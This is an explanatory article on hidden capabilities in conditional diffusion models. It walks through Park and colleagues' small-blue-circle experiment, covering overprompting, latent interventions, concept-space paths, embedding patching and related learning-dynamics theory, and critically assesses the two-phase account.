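# Hidden capabilities in diffusion models that latent interventions reveal before prompts succeed

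## Conditional diffusion models, concepts and unseen combinations

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by gradually removing noise from a field of random pixels. A conditional diffusion model also receives a description of the wanted picture, which may be a caption or a short list of numbers. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion are conditional diffusion models. People usually judge what such a model can draw by giving it a description and looking at the result. This test misses hidden capabilities, which are abilities to produce pictures that the model fails to draw from an ordinary description but can draw when it is controlled in some other way.

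The main example is a very small experiment in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of coloured circles, leaving small blue circles out of the training set. Partway through training, the description of a small blue circle still produced a small red one. When the researchers altered the signal that carries the description inside the model, small blue circles appeared without further training. The model may already have been able to draw them, even though the ordinary description did not yet trigger that ability, or the alteration may have done part of the drawing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing where the description enters the model and what "can draw" means.

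### From noise to picture

The network is trained to predict the noise added to an image. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced this form of training, after the more obvious option of predicting the clean image gave worse samples in early experiments.

One training step runs as follows, in roughly the notation of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Take an image x from the training set together with its conditioning vector c, the list of numbers that tells the model what to draw. Pick a noise level at random, and a field of Gaussian noise ε the size of the image. Then mix the two:

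z = αx + σε, where α² + σ² = 1

With α close to 1 the picture is almost clean, and with α close to 0 only static remains. The network receives z, the noise level and c, and returns a guess at the noise, ε̂(z, c). The loss is the squared error of that guess,

‖ε − ε̂(z, c)‖²

and an optimizer nudges the network's weights to reduce it, over and over, for many images and noise levels. Probability theory would recommend a somewhat different weighting of the noise levels. As Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) explain in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the plain squared error won out because it gave much better images.

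The conditioning vector c lowers this loss only by making the noise easier to predict, so the loss doesn't directly reward drawing what c describes. For example, if c specifies that the circle is blue, the network can better separate the circle's blue from the random blue in the noise. Information about a feature therefore lowers the loss more when the feature changes many pixels by a large amount than when it is barely visible.

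To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise ε̂ in the current z, and the sampler uses this prediction to estimate the clean image as (z − σε̂)/α. The sampler then combines the current z, this estimate and a little fresh noise to produce a slightly less noisy z. The estimate at the last step is the finished image. The network receives the conditioning vector at every step, so any change to the vector affects the image from the first step to the last.

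The circle experiments use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image through several resolutions and then enlarges it again. The conditioning vector has three numbers for colour (red, green and blue intensities) and one for size. A small two-layer network turns it into a longer internal vector, the condition embedding, which the U-Net uses. Park and colleagues built the U-Net from repeated units called residual blocks and gave each block its own embedding network.

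The model can be steered at several points in this design. Overprompting changes the conditioning vector, for instance by specifying a stronger blue than any in the training set. A linear latent intervention adds or subtracts concept directions in the condition embedding, such as by adding "blue" and subtracting "large", without changing the input. Classifier-free guidance acts later, on the predicted noise.

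Guidance needs a small change to training. With some probability (one time in five in the circle experiments) the trainer replaces c with a blank, written ∅, so that the same network learns to guess noise both with and without a description. During sampling the two guesses go into one formula, which Ho and Salimans give as

guided guess = (1 + w) · ε̂(z, c) − w · ε̂(z, ∅)

At w = 0 this is the ordinary conditional guess. As w grows, the result moves further in the direction the description already favoured. The effect is similar to favouring images whose description a classifier could identify with confidence, and it reduces variety. Park and colleagues write the same formula with a weight equal to 1 + w, so a weight of 1 in their paper means no extra guidance. They used a vector filled with −1 for the blank description, because a vector of zeros was too close to the colours the model could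 handle. Guidance only amplifies the effect a description already has, so if the network treats the description of a small blue circle much like that of a small red one, more guidance should produce a more pronounced small red circle.

### The missing cell

The experiment uses two sizes and two colours, which make four classes. Park and colleagues generated 2,048 images per class, each with a circle at a random position, and trained on three of the classes.

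| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | in training | in training |
| **Small** | in training | held out |

They label the classes 00, 01, 10 and 11, with 11 as the small blue circle. The first digit stands for size in the paper's description of the set-up but for colour in its equations, so plain names such as "small blue circle" are less ambiguous.

The small blue circle is an unseen combination because small size and blue color each occur in training, but never together. Drawing it correctly is a case of compositional generalization, which Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, describes as generating convincing samples for combinations of conditions outside the training distribution. In extrapolation, by contrast, a single value lies outside the training range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn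 to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested a model trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It drew the right size every time for radii it had trained on and 96.8% of the time for untrained radii within that range, but only 51.5% of the time for radii outside it. The overprompted description of a small blue circle contains an out-of-range value, while the ordinary description does not.

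The training set does not determine what belongs in the missing cell. If the three classes are equally common, a third of the training images are blue and a third are small. If size and colour were independent, one in nine would be both, but none are. A network could fit these data by treating size and colour separately, or by a clumsier rule on which small circles are always red. Both rules fit the training images equally well and differ only in the missing cell.

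Much of this builds on an earlier synthetic study from the same group, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained diffusion models on circles and triangles in two colours and two sizes, and counted how many of these attributes differed between each unseen class and the nearest trained one. The models mastered classes that differed in one attribute before the class that differed in two, and success on the latter came abruptly. Okawa and colleagues attributed this to the need for every component skill to work at once.

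The four-cell grid is an easy test, and later work has used harder ones. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) attributes the earlier successes to the use of single objects with continuous attributes, a setting that covers the possible combinations densely. In its experiments, accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more of them were held out, and larger datasets helped only a little. Sethi and colleagues similarly found that models trained on many combinations with few images of each did better than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. Bradley tested models on length generalization, the ability to generate scenes with more objects than in training, using CLEVR, a collection of synthetic scenes with simple solid objects. Some models succeeded and others failed. In those that succeeded, the noise prediction for a given pixel depended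 on only a few other pixels and a few of the conditions. Enforcing that locality in a failing model made it succeed. So a diffusion model may or may not learn the compositional structure of its data, and the result from the four-cell grid is weak evidence of how often it does.

### Concept space, capability and concept signal

Park and colleagues give formal definitions of what the model is supposed to have learned. They begin with a data-generating process G, a recipe that takes a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, z_d) and returns an image. Each number stands for one concept, such as colour or size. The recipe is invertible, so each image goes with exactly one list, and the concepts vary independently: P(z) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_d). Concept space is the set of all the lists that this process can produce,

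S = {z | z ~ P(Z)}

Concept space has one axis per concept, such as colour or size. A small blue circle has a position in this space even if the training set contains none, and moving along the colour axis changes colour while size stays fixed. A separate image classifier judges the colour and size of the model's images, which gives them positions that can be tracked during training.

Park and colleagues define the conditioning vector h as another function of the concepts, h = M(z). M may leave out some concepts, as a caption does when it omits a word. For the circles, h gives colour and size exactly and omits only properties the experiment does not test, such as position.

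A concept class is a set of lists in which some of the numbers have fixed values. "Blue circles" is one such class, with color and shape fixed and size left free. Two classes C and C′ differ in the k-th concept if every list in C matches a list in C′ in every number except the k-th. A model has the capability to alter the k-th concept if, for any class C that it saw in training, it can produce samples from a class C′ that differs from C in that concept.

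On the grid, this means starting from a class in the training set and changing one attribute. Turning a large red circle blue shows little, because large blue circles are also in the training set. The missing class, the small blue circle, can be reached by turning a small red circle blue or by shrinking a large blue one, so it tests the colour and size capabilities together.

Park and colleagues define a capability by what a model can produce, and they state outright that the definition does not depend on how one gets the output. The conditioning used in the test need not be the conditioning used in training. If an altered embedding yields small blue circles, the model has the capability, even if the ordinary description does not yield them. Without that clause, "hidden capability" would be a contradiction. But the clause puts no limit on how much the intervention may contribute, so a sufficiently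 elaborate one could in principle supply the picture itself. The definition also does not specify how often the output must be right. Park and colleagues use 80% accuracy to measure learning speed and 50% to mark when a capability has arrived.

Their last definition concerns the data. The concept signal of the i-th concept is

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

the absolute value of the derivative of the data-generating process with respect to that concept. It measures how strongly the image changes when the concept changes a little and everything else stays fixed. (This σ has nothing to do with the σ that sets the noise level.) The link to training is the one already noted: a network that guesses noise gains most from information that accounts for large differences between pixels.

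Park and colleagues can vary this quantity. For a strong colour signal, they centred red on (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue on (0.1, 0.1, 0.9); for a weak one, they used (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Going from red to blue therefore shifts the red and blue channels by 0.8 with the strong signal and 0.2 with the weak one. The derivative is also four times larger with the strong signal if the concept runs from 0 for red to 1 for blue, but it would be the same for both if measured against the raw colour values. Individual images vary around these centres. The researchers scaled that variation with the gap between the centres, so that interpolating between nearby colours would not make the missing class easier to reach in one dataset than in another.

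### Competence and performance

The idea that a system can have an ability without showing it comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue affect performance but not competence. Park and colleagues borrow the distinction and illustrate it with a bilingual person who uses one of their languages only when the situation demands it. An observer who never creates that situation will underestimate what the person knows.

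Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues for applying the distinction to machines. In the paper's examples, removing an obstacle to performance reveals an ability in babies and confirms the lack of one in chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as though unaware that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they drop toys because their hands are clumsy. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, which could be due to their vocal tract, but a chimpanzee raised with sign language still failed to acquire its grammar.

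It is awkward to say that a network that draws circles has "knowledge". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, instead distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, so a system's success or failure does not prove whether it has the competence. One of their examples is similar to the circle case. Networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) can form a general method for the task while memorized answers still interfere with it, so their scores on new sums improve only once training has cleared the memorized answers away.

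Much here depends on the phrase "under ideal conditions", which nobody has defined for a diffusion model. The psychologists changed what the babies looked at and how they measured the response, but they did not intervene in the babies' brains. A latent intervention changes the signal inside the network while it is generating an image. That is a much larger intervention, so its success is harder to interpret as evidence of what the model could already do.

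## The small blue circle experiment

The main experiment takes little compute to repeat. Park and colleagues trained each model in about 20 minutes on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the five training runs behind the main result took less than two hours in total. They estimate that all the experiments in the paper would take roughly 100 processor-hours, and the whole project took about 500. Their public code helps with replication because the paper omits a few settings and describes others in two different ways.

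### The images and the network

The program that draws the training images controls six properties: shape, horizontal position, vertical position, colour, size and background colour. In the main experiment the shape is always a circle.

"Red" and "blue" are ranges of colour here. For each image, the program picks every colour value at random from a short interval around the centre for that class. In one example, the centre for red is (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), so the red value falls between 0.7 and 0.9, and the green and blue values between 0.1 and 0.3. The conditioning vector contains the exact values for that image, so the model never receives the word "blue". It learns from many slightly different blues, and a researcher can later ask for a blue outside the range.

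Park and colleagues tested for hidden capabilities in a model trained with the weak colour signal. Their example centres, given earlier, are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) for red and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for blue, both greyish. If the random variation is the same fraction of the gap between the centres as in the example above, the blue value of a blue training circle ranged only from about 0.57 to 0.63.

The main settings are as follows.

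| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Training set | 2,048 images in each of three classes, 6,144 in all |
| Image size | 32 by 32 pixels, three colour channels |
| U-Net width | 64, 128 and 256 channels at successive resolutions |
| U-Net layers | two residual blocks before each reduction in resolution, with self-attention at the lowest |
| Condition embedding | a separate two-layer network in every residual block, 256 hidden units |
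| Noise-level embedding | 64 sine and cosine values, then a two-layer network with 256 hidden units |
| Optimizer | AdamW, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 0.01 |
| Training length | 20,000 gradient steps |
| Runs | five random seeds |

A gradient step is one update of the network's weights, based on a small batch of images. Each of the five runs uses a different seed, which determines the training images and the network's starting weights.

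The model is a variational diffusion model, so training also adjusts its noise schedule. The schedule is linear in γ, defined by α²/σ² = e^(−γ) in the earlier notation for mixing picture and noise. At the start of training, γ runs from −5, where the picture is about 148 times as strong as the noise, to 10, where the noise is about 22,000 times as strong as the picture. Park and colleagues wanted a schedule that could adapt because plain circles probably stand out from noise differently than photographs do. This type of model also lets the experimenter choose the number of denoising steps after training.

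The paper gives the ranges that the researchers searched for batch size (32 to 256 images) and number of denoising steps (100 to 400), but not the values used in the main runs. They also varied the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of channels and the scale of the starting weights, and tried a second optimizer. None of these changes affected the results qualitatively. At those batch sizes, 20,000 training steps amount to about 100 to 800 passes through the training set. By step 6,000, the important moment in training, the model has seen every training image at least 30 times.

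### Scoring the pictures

The image classifier for the generated pictures consists of a U-Net, a pooling layer that condenses the U-Net's output, and a separate output layer for each concept, so it classifies colour and size independently. A picture counts as correct only if both are right, a measure the paper calls joint accuracy.

Park and colleagues trained the classifier for 10,000 steps on 4,096 images per class. They made these images as varied as they could without letting the classes overlap, and the classifier then scored 100% on images it had not seen. (The main text of the paper describes the pooling as average pooling and the appendix as max pooling. The main text also says that the classifier learned from the diffusion model's own training data, while the appendix describes this separate, more varied sample.)

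The variety matters because a model given an exaggerated blue may draw a circle bluer than any in its training set, and a classifier that knew only greyish blues could misjudge it. It also makes the classifier lenient. The colour output has to choose between red and blue, so a picture passes if it is closer to blue, whether or not it has the shade that the ordinary description specifies. The accuracy scores therefore measure whether the model combined the right two concepts, not how exactly it followed the numbers.

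To plot the model's position in concept space, the researchers averaged the classifier's outputs over the five seeds and 32 generated images. If the accuracy curves were also computed from 32 images per run, a score near 50% could easily be off by nine percentage points. An error that size is too large to distinguish a method that scores 50% from one that scores 60%, but small enough to tell a run that almost always fails from one that almost always succeeds.

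### Three ways of asking

The researchers saved copies of the model at intervals during training. They then asked each copy for a small blue circle in three ways, without training it any further.

Ordinary prompting gives the model the conditioning vector that normally describes the picture. The colour values are (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and the fourth number is the usual value for a small circle.

Overprompting leaves the size unchanged and exaggerates the colour. Park and colleagues tried five colour vectors, with blue values of 0.6, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Red and green each equal 1 minus the blue value, so the vectors run from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

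They reported the highest joint accuracy among the five. The first vector is the ordinary blue, so this maximum can't be lower than the ordinary score on the same pictures. The second is probably already outside the training range, by the estimate above. The last raises the blue value by 0.35, nearly twice the 0.2 step that separates red from blue in the training data.

Anyone repeating the experiment should take the direction of the exaggeration from these five vectors rather than from the appendix's description of it as a continuation of the line from red to blue. Green would stay at 0.4 along that line, because red and blue circles have the same amount of green. In the five vectors, green falls together with red, so they move towards pure blue, (0, 0, 1). The paper's two illustrations of overprompting, (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.8), also move towards pure blue but are not among the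 five.

The linear latent intervention changes the condition embedding according to the formula

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

Here h is the embedding of the ordinary description and h′ is the altered embedding that the U-Net receives. (In its general definitions the paper uses h for the conditioning vector itself. The α in this formula sets the strength of the intervention and has no connection with the α that mixes picture and noise.)

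The vector h_blue takes two steps to make. First, the researchers put a very blue colour, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), through the embedding network. The result, which can be called b, marks a "blue" direction in the space of embeddings. Second, they project h onto that direction, which means finding the part of h that points along b:

h_blue = [(h · b) / (b · b)] b

The dot means the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The researchers make h_large the same way, from the embedding of a description with size 0.7.

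Suppose, as a toy example, that embeddings have only two numbers, with h = (2, 1), a blue direction of (1, 0) and a large direction of (0, 1). Then h_blue = (2, 0) and h_large = (0, 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the altered embedding is (2, 1) + (2, 0) − (0, 0.5) = (4, 0.5), which doubles the blue part and halves the large part.

Real directions don't have to be at right angles. If the large direction were (1, 1) instead, h_large would be (1.5, 1.5), and the same settings would give (3.25, 0.25). Subtracting "large" would then also remove some of the added blue. Some overlap seems likely, because both directions come from the same network and every blue circle in the training set was large. This overlap may be why the formula has a β term, since without it a push towards blue could also make the circle large.

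Park and colleagues tried all sixteen combinations of α = 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 with β = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the two directions were at right angles, these values of α would multiply the "blue" part of the embedding by 1.1, 2, 3 and 5, and these values of β would leave 90%, 75%, 50% and none of the "large" part.

The length of b cancels out of the projection formula, so the very strong blue used to make b sets only the direction of the push, and α sets the strength. The intervention can only rescale a component already in h, which makes it more restricted than adding a fixed "blue" vector from outside. If the embedding of the ordinary description had no component along b, h_blue would be zero and α would have no effect. This restriction does not prove that the ordinary embedding already represents blue, because b is the embedding of a complete description rather than the difference between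 a blue embedding and a red one. It may therefore include features that all embeddings share, and a large α would amplify those too.

The paper writes the formula with a single h, but each residual block has its own embedding network, so the calculation presumably happens separately in each block, with that block's own blue and large directions.

### Where the interventions act

Overprompting changes the inputs to the embedding networks, and the linear latent intervention changes their outputs. "Latent" here refers to those outputs, not to the half-finished picture inside the U-Net. Both methods act on the conditioning pathway, the part of the model that carries the description to the U-Net. The U-Net's weights don't change, and its image features change only because it receives a different description.

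A success therefore shows that, at that point in training, some embedding makes the U-Net draw a small blue circle, even though the embedding of the ordinary description does not. In this sense the U-Net can already draw the picture, and the prompt fails because the description is not mapped to an embedding that produces it.

Overprompting produces only embeddings that the network assigns to some list of colour and size values, though those values may be extreme, while the latent intervention can produce embeddings that no such list would give. Overprompting is therefore the more conservative test. A user could also carry it out by entering numbers into the model, without access to its internals.

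### What ordinary prompting draws first

Early in training, the ordinary description of a small blue circle produces an image close to one of the training classes rather than a random mess. Which class depends on whether colour or size has the stronger concept signal. If size does, the model draws a small red circle, with the right size but the wrong colour. If colour does, it draws a large blue one. Park and colleagues call this phase concept memorization. The more unequal the two signals are, the closer the images come to the training class, and the longer the model takes to move away from it.

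The model needed fewer steps to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles when the gap between red and blue, or between large and small, was wider. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern in an abstract learning problem that replaces images with points in concept space. There too, concept signal sets the rate at which a model learns to control a concept, and even a linear regression model reproduces the effect.

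A weak colour signal suits the main test because the ordinary prompt then fails in a known way, by giving a small circle of the wrong colour. The researchers therefore knew which concept to strengthen, and overprompting exaggerates only the colour. An evaluator who did not know what the model was getting wrong would have had to search more widely.

### Results in the five runs

The three methods gave clearly different results.

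| Way of asking | What changes | Settings tried | Result in the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | nothing | one | some runs reach about 100% after roughly 8,000 steps, others fail |
| Overprompting | input of the embedding networks | five colours | all runs succeed, from about 6,000 steps |
| Linear latent intervention | output of the embedding networks | sixteen pairs of α and β | all runs succeed, from about 6,000 steps |

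In the runs where ordinary prompting eventually works, it starts working about 2,000 steps after the interventions do. That gap is a tenth of the full training run, or around two minutes of computing. The runs where ordinary prompting fails are more interesting, because both interventions still bring out small blue circles from about step 6,000. Someone who tested those models only with the ordinary description would conclude that they had never learned to combine small with blue.

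A run can "fail" even if its accuracy rises above zero at times. In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Park and colleagues described some seeds as unstable. In the stable runs, accuracy reached about 100% and stayed there, while in the unstable ones it went up and down. Whether an unstable run counted as a failure would then depend partly on which saved copy of the model was tested.

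Overprompting and the latent intervention act in different places, yet in every run, whatever the seed, they start to succeed at about the same training step. Neither works before then, so something in the model has to change before pushing the description towards blue can produce the right picture. This point in training coincides with a sharp turn in the model's path through concept space. In some runs, the ordinary description also began to work at about this point when the researchers replaced the model's embedding networks with those from the end of training.

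Across the five runs, ordinary prompting and the two interventions differ greatly in average accuracy and in spread. The standard deviation across seeds is large for ordinary prompting and small for both interventions. Park and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, on the grounds that most of their conclusions were qualitative. Five runs are enough to show that the gap exists and can be wide, but too few to estimate how often a model of this kind would fail under ordinary prompting. The step counts of 6,000 and 8,000 are approximate and apply to one strength of colour signal.

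### A third concept, and the workshop version

Park and colleagues also ran a version with three concepts, in which the conditioning vector specifies background colour as well as the circle's colour and size. They trained the model on one starting class and the three classes that differ from it in a single property, then prompted it for classes that differ in two or all three. When the circle's colour had the strongest signal, ordinary prompting eventually produced the class that differs in all three. When size had the strongest signal, ordinary prompting still failed after 80,000 steps on two of the test classes, including the one that differs in all three.

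So ordinary prompting can also fail outside the four-cell grid. These runs are weaker evidence for a hidden capability, because the researchers inferred from sharp turns in the model's path through concept space that it could already vary the background, and they did not report interventions that produced the missing pictures. In the June 2024 version, Park and colleagues suspected that the model had not learned to generalize the background colour, although its path suggested that the capability was there. In the final version, they state that the capability had already emerged.

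A short version of the work, *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, appeared in July 2024 at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In it, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) proposed "embedding disentanglement" as another measure of what a model can do. Disentanglement normally means that a network represents different properties separately, so the measure presumably tests whether colour and size have their own directions in the condition embedding. Researchers could use such a measure without generating pictures or trying sixteen settings, but it would test less. A disentangled embedding shows that colour and size reach the U-Net as separate signals. It doesn't show that the U-Net can turn an unfamiliar pair of signals into a picture, and the only way to check that is to generate one.

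## The case that the model has the ability and the prompt lags behind

Park and colleagues explain the gap by dividing training into two phases. First the model learns to vary colour and size independently, which gives it the ability to draw a small blue circle. Later it learns to connect the ordinary description to that ability. In between, the ability exists but the description doesn't trigger it, so a user who enters the usual four numbers for a small blue circle gets a small red one.

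This account also explains why the interventions fail early in training. Pushing towards blue produces small blue circles from about step 6,000 but not on earlier copies of the model, as one would expect if the model first had to learn to vary colour and size independently.

The account also fits the runs in which ordinary prompting never became reliable, since they would have completed the first phase but not the second. In the workshop version, Park and colleagues wrote that the capability appears "long before" the behaviour. That describes these runs better than the successful ones, in which prompting worked soon after the capability appeared.

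### One path through concept space

More evidence comes from the pictures the model produces from the ordinary prompt while that prompt still fails. Park and colleagues plotted these pictures in concept space, with colour on the horizontal axis (0 for red, 1 for blue) and size on the vertical axis (0 for large, 1 for small). The small blue circle sits at (1, 1) and the small red one at (0, 1). Each saved copy of the model gives one point, and the points form a path when followed in training order.

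In the model with the weak colour signal, which was also the one used for the interventions, the path first moves towards (0, 1), the small red circle. This is concept memorization, in which the model treats an unfamiliar description as if it belonged to a familiar class. Despite the name, the model need not be copying particular training images.

This mistake is natural given the training data, in which every small circle is red. A network that has learned to use the size value but still largely ignores the weaker colour signal will therefore draw small circles in red. The model also gets size right before colour on classes it was trained on, so the order doesn't depend on the combination being new. Park and colleagues suggest that a text-to-image model whose training stops early may be in the same state, and respond to a prompt for an unseen combination with the nearest class it was trained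 on.

Then the path turns sharply to the right. The circles stay small and become bluer, and in the successful runs the path goes on to (1, 1).

The researchers marked the point on each path where the interventions produced the right picture half the time, and this point falls at the turn. They checked this for four seeds and for several strengths of the colour signal. For the different signal strengths, they also marked the stretch where success rose from 25% to 75%. This agreement is the best evidence for the two-phase account. The turn appears in pictures from the ordinary description, while the marks come from exaggerated or altered descriptions, so the method of measurement doesn't force them to line up.

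It also means that the ability is not completely hidden at this stage, since ordinary pictures alone could reveal a change if their colour were scored on a continuous scale. But a position halfway along the path is ambiguous. At (0.5, 1), the model might be drawing purple circles, or red ones half the time and blue ones the other half. If the position is an average over several seeds, it may also be that some runs have turned and others have not, so the separate paths for the four seeds matter.

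The usual training curves do not show the turn. Park and colleagues plotted the loss for the three training classes, but a model can learn to draw small blue circles without predicting noise any better or worse on those classes. Joint accuracy on the unseen class does not show the turn either, because it stays low while the circles drift from red towards blue and rises only once the ordinary prompt starts to work.

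A different error measure, the squared distance between the model's position and (1, 1), does show the detour. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, by an overlapping team, tracks this distance in a repeat of the circle experiment with colour gaps from 0.2 to 0.7. The distance falls, rises while the path bends towards the memorized class, and then falls for good.

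Park and colleagues propose that evaluators could test this kind of generalization by monitoring a model's path through concept space. Evaluators would need to know which concepts matter and have a reliable classifier for each, which is easy for circles.

### An equation with the turn built in

Park and colleagues also wrote down a short equation that reproduces the shape of the paths. It treats the model's position as a ball rolling downhill towards a target, and lets the target move during training. The moving target is

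d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) · 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂)))

Here t is training time, and t̂ is the time when the model learns the concept. The initial target z̃ comes from the memorized class, and ẑ is the true target. The fraction is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 well before t̂, one half at t̂, and close to 1 well after it. So d(t) moves from the memorized value to the true one. For colour in the example above, z̃ is 0 (red) and ẑ is 1 (blue).

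Let z₁ be the colour coordinate and z₂ the size coordinate. When size has the stronger signal, the height of the hill is

L = (1/2a) · (d(t) − z₁)² + (a/2) · (1 − z₂)²

and the position moves in the direction that lowers L fastest, which gives

dz₁/dt = (d(t) − z₁) / a

dz₂/dt = a · (1 − z₂)

Each coordinate approaches its target at its own rate. The number a depends on how far apart the two concept signals are. If a is larger than 1, size moves quickly and colour slowly.

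For illustration, take a = 2 and t̂ = 10, and start the model at (0, 0).

| Time | Colour target d | Colour z₁ | Size z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The position climbs to the small red circle, waits there, and then turns right towards the small blue one.

The published equation attaches the sigmoid to the concept with the stronger signal, apparently by mistake. When size is stronger, its target is "small" in both the memorized class and the true one, so the sigmoid has no effect. Both coordinates then move toward 1 from the start, and the path never stops at the small red circle. The version above attaches the sigmoid to the weaker concept, as the accompanying description requires.

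The equation shows that a late change in one target is enough to produce a path of this shape. But Park and colleagues built that change into the equation, so it can't show that training has two phases. The equation doesn't determine t̂ or explain why the target should move. It also has no term for an intervention, so it would be the same whether or not the model had a hidden ability while it was still producing small red circles.

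### A turn that comes out of training itself

The missing derivation is the subject of *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*. Its model has a much simpler task, which is to return a list of numbers unchanged. The training lists form clusters, each lying along the axis of one concept, and the test list combines all the concepts. For a network with one layer and very small starting weights, the output for concept k at time t is approximately

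[1 − e^(−r·t)] · μ, with r = v + μ²/s

where μ is the strength of that concept's signal, v is the variance of the data along its axis and s is the number of concepts. With two concepts of strength 1 and 2 and a variance of 0.0025, the rates r are about 0.5 and 2, so the network learns the stronger concept four times as fast. This accounts for the order of learning. It doesn't produce a turn, because each concept approaches its target without affecting the other.

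In a two-layer linear network, the output changes direction during training without anyone choosing a switching time. Early in training, the weights that wrongly connect one concept to another grow along with the correct ones, which can move the output towards the unseen combination by accident. The correct weight for the strongest concept then grows large enough to suppress the wrong ones, and the output moves back towards a training cluster. It moves towards the unseen combination again only when the correct weight for the next concept has grown.

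This result supports Park and colleagues by showing that ordinary training can produce detours and turns, but it also weakens the turn as evidence for a hidden ability. The small linear network's path turns even though it has no separate embedding network that could lag behind. And because the network is linear, doubling the input for a half-learned concept doubles the output, so exaggerating the input would help even though there is no fully learned skill for a better prompt to elicit. The case for two phases therefore depends mainly on the interventions and their timing, with the turn as supporting evidence.

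The same theory describes a way for training to fail permanently. If a wrong connection grows too large before the network suppresses it, it can push the correct weight for some concept to zero before that weight has started to grow. The output then stays at a point that combines some of the concepts and lacks another. A network in this state does not have the ability, and exaggerating the input would not bring it out because the relevant weight is zero. By contrast, both interventions worked on all the circle runs that failed under ordinary prompting. On this point the evidence favours Park and colleagues, since the models in those runs had not lost the concept of blue for small circles.

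### Swapping in the finished embedding network

If the second phase mainly improves the embedding networks, an early U-Net should work well with late embedding networks. Park and colleagues tested this by patching. They took the embedding module from the last saved copy of the model in a training run, put it into earlier copies, and gave these hybrids the ordinary description of a small blue circle.

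This test is cleaner than the interventions in one respect, because the researchers didn't have to choose a direction or tune its strength, and they used the input an ordinary user would give. It also separates the two parts of the model that the two-phase account treats differently.

Patching produced the picture about as early as the interventions did for some of the five seeds, but not for others. In the main text, Park and colleagues describe the success as the final model responding to the ordinary description, and infer that the second phase mainly aligns the input with representations the model already has. In the appendix, they conclude more cautiously that the roles of the embedding module and the U-Net "might" separate in some runs.

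The condition in the main text is reasonable, because an embedding network that never learns to handle the description can't help when it is moved into an earlier copy of the model. If the swap failed in exactly the runs where ordinary prompting still failed at the end, the results would fit the two-phase account perfectly. A failed swap in a run where prompting eventually worked would be a problem for the account, because the U-Net in that run must also have kept changing in some way that mattered. The write-up doesn't compare swap and prompting results seed by seed, and with five seeds a single mismatch would make a difference.

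An embedding module from the end of training has had up to 14,000 more steps of learning than the U-Net from step 6,000. When a hybrid of the two works, it shows that the early U-Net can already use the finished module's output, which strongly supports the claim that the U-Net was ready. But the early model as a whole still lacked something that took further training to acquire. A useful check would be the reverse swap, which pairs an early embedding module with a finished U-Net. If the embedding module is what keeps prompts from working, this hybrid should fail.

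### Turns without a successful prompt

The experiment that adds background colour as a third concept extends the argument to cases where the ordinary prompt never succeeded. When the circle's colour had the strongest signal, the paths for different classes separated along that axis first. The model initially generated one of the unseen classes as the training class that matched it on the two strongest concepts, and then the unseen class's path suddenly curved away, much as in the simpler experiment. A stronger signal for one concept also changed, to a lesser degree, how fast the model learned the others.

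For the two classes that still failed after 80,000 steps, Park and colleagues inferred from sharp turns that the model could already vary the background. They treated the turn as a marker for the ability because both arrived together in the experiment with two concepts. This is a reasonable guess, but the linear theory offers a competing explanation. In its failed case with three concepts, the path also ended at a combination of two, with the third permanently missing. Strengthening the background colour in the condition embedding could distinguish between these explanations. The missing pictures should appear if the model has the ability, but no strength of intervention should produce them if it has lost the concept.

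### The general hypothesis

Park and colleagues hypothesize from these results that generative models in general have hidden capabilities that are "learned suddenly and consistently during training", and that ordinary prompting may not elicit them. They make a stronger claim in their discussion, where they describe concept learning as "a well-controlled phase transition in model capability" and add that a single, predefined prompt may only start to elicit the capability arbitrarily late, depending on factors such as the strength of the concept signal.

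The word "arbitrarily" makes the hypothesis hard to test with prompts alone, because however long a prompt keeps failing, a supporter can say that the model has the ability and the prompt doesn't elicit it yet. Only the failure of an intervention that should work could count against the hypothesis, so it is important to decide in advance which interventions are fair. "Consistently" is easier to check, and the five runs support it for small blue circles.

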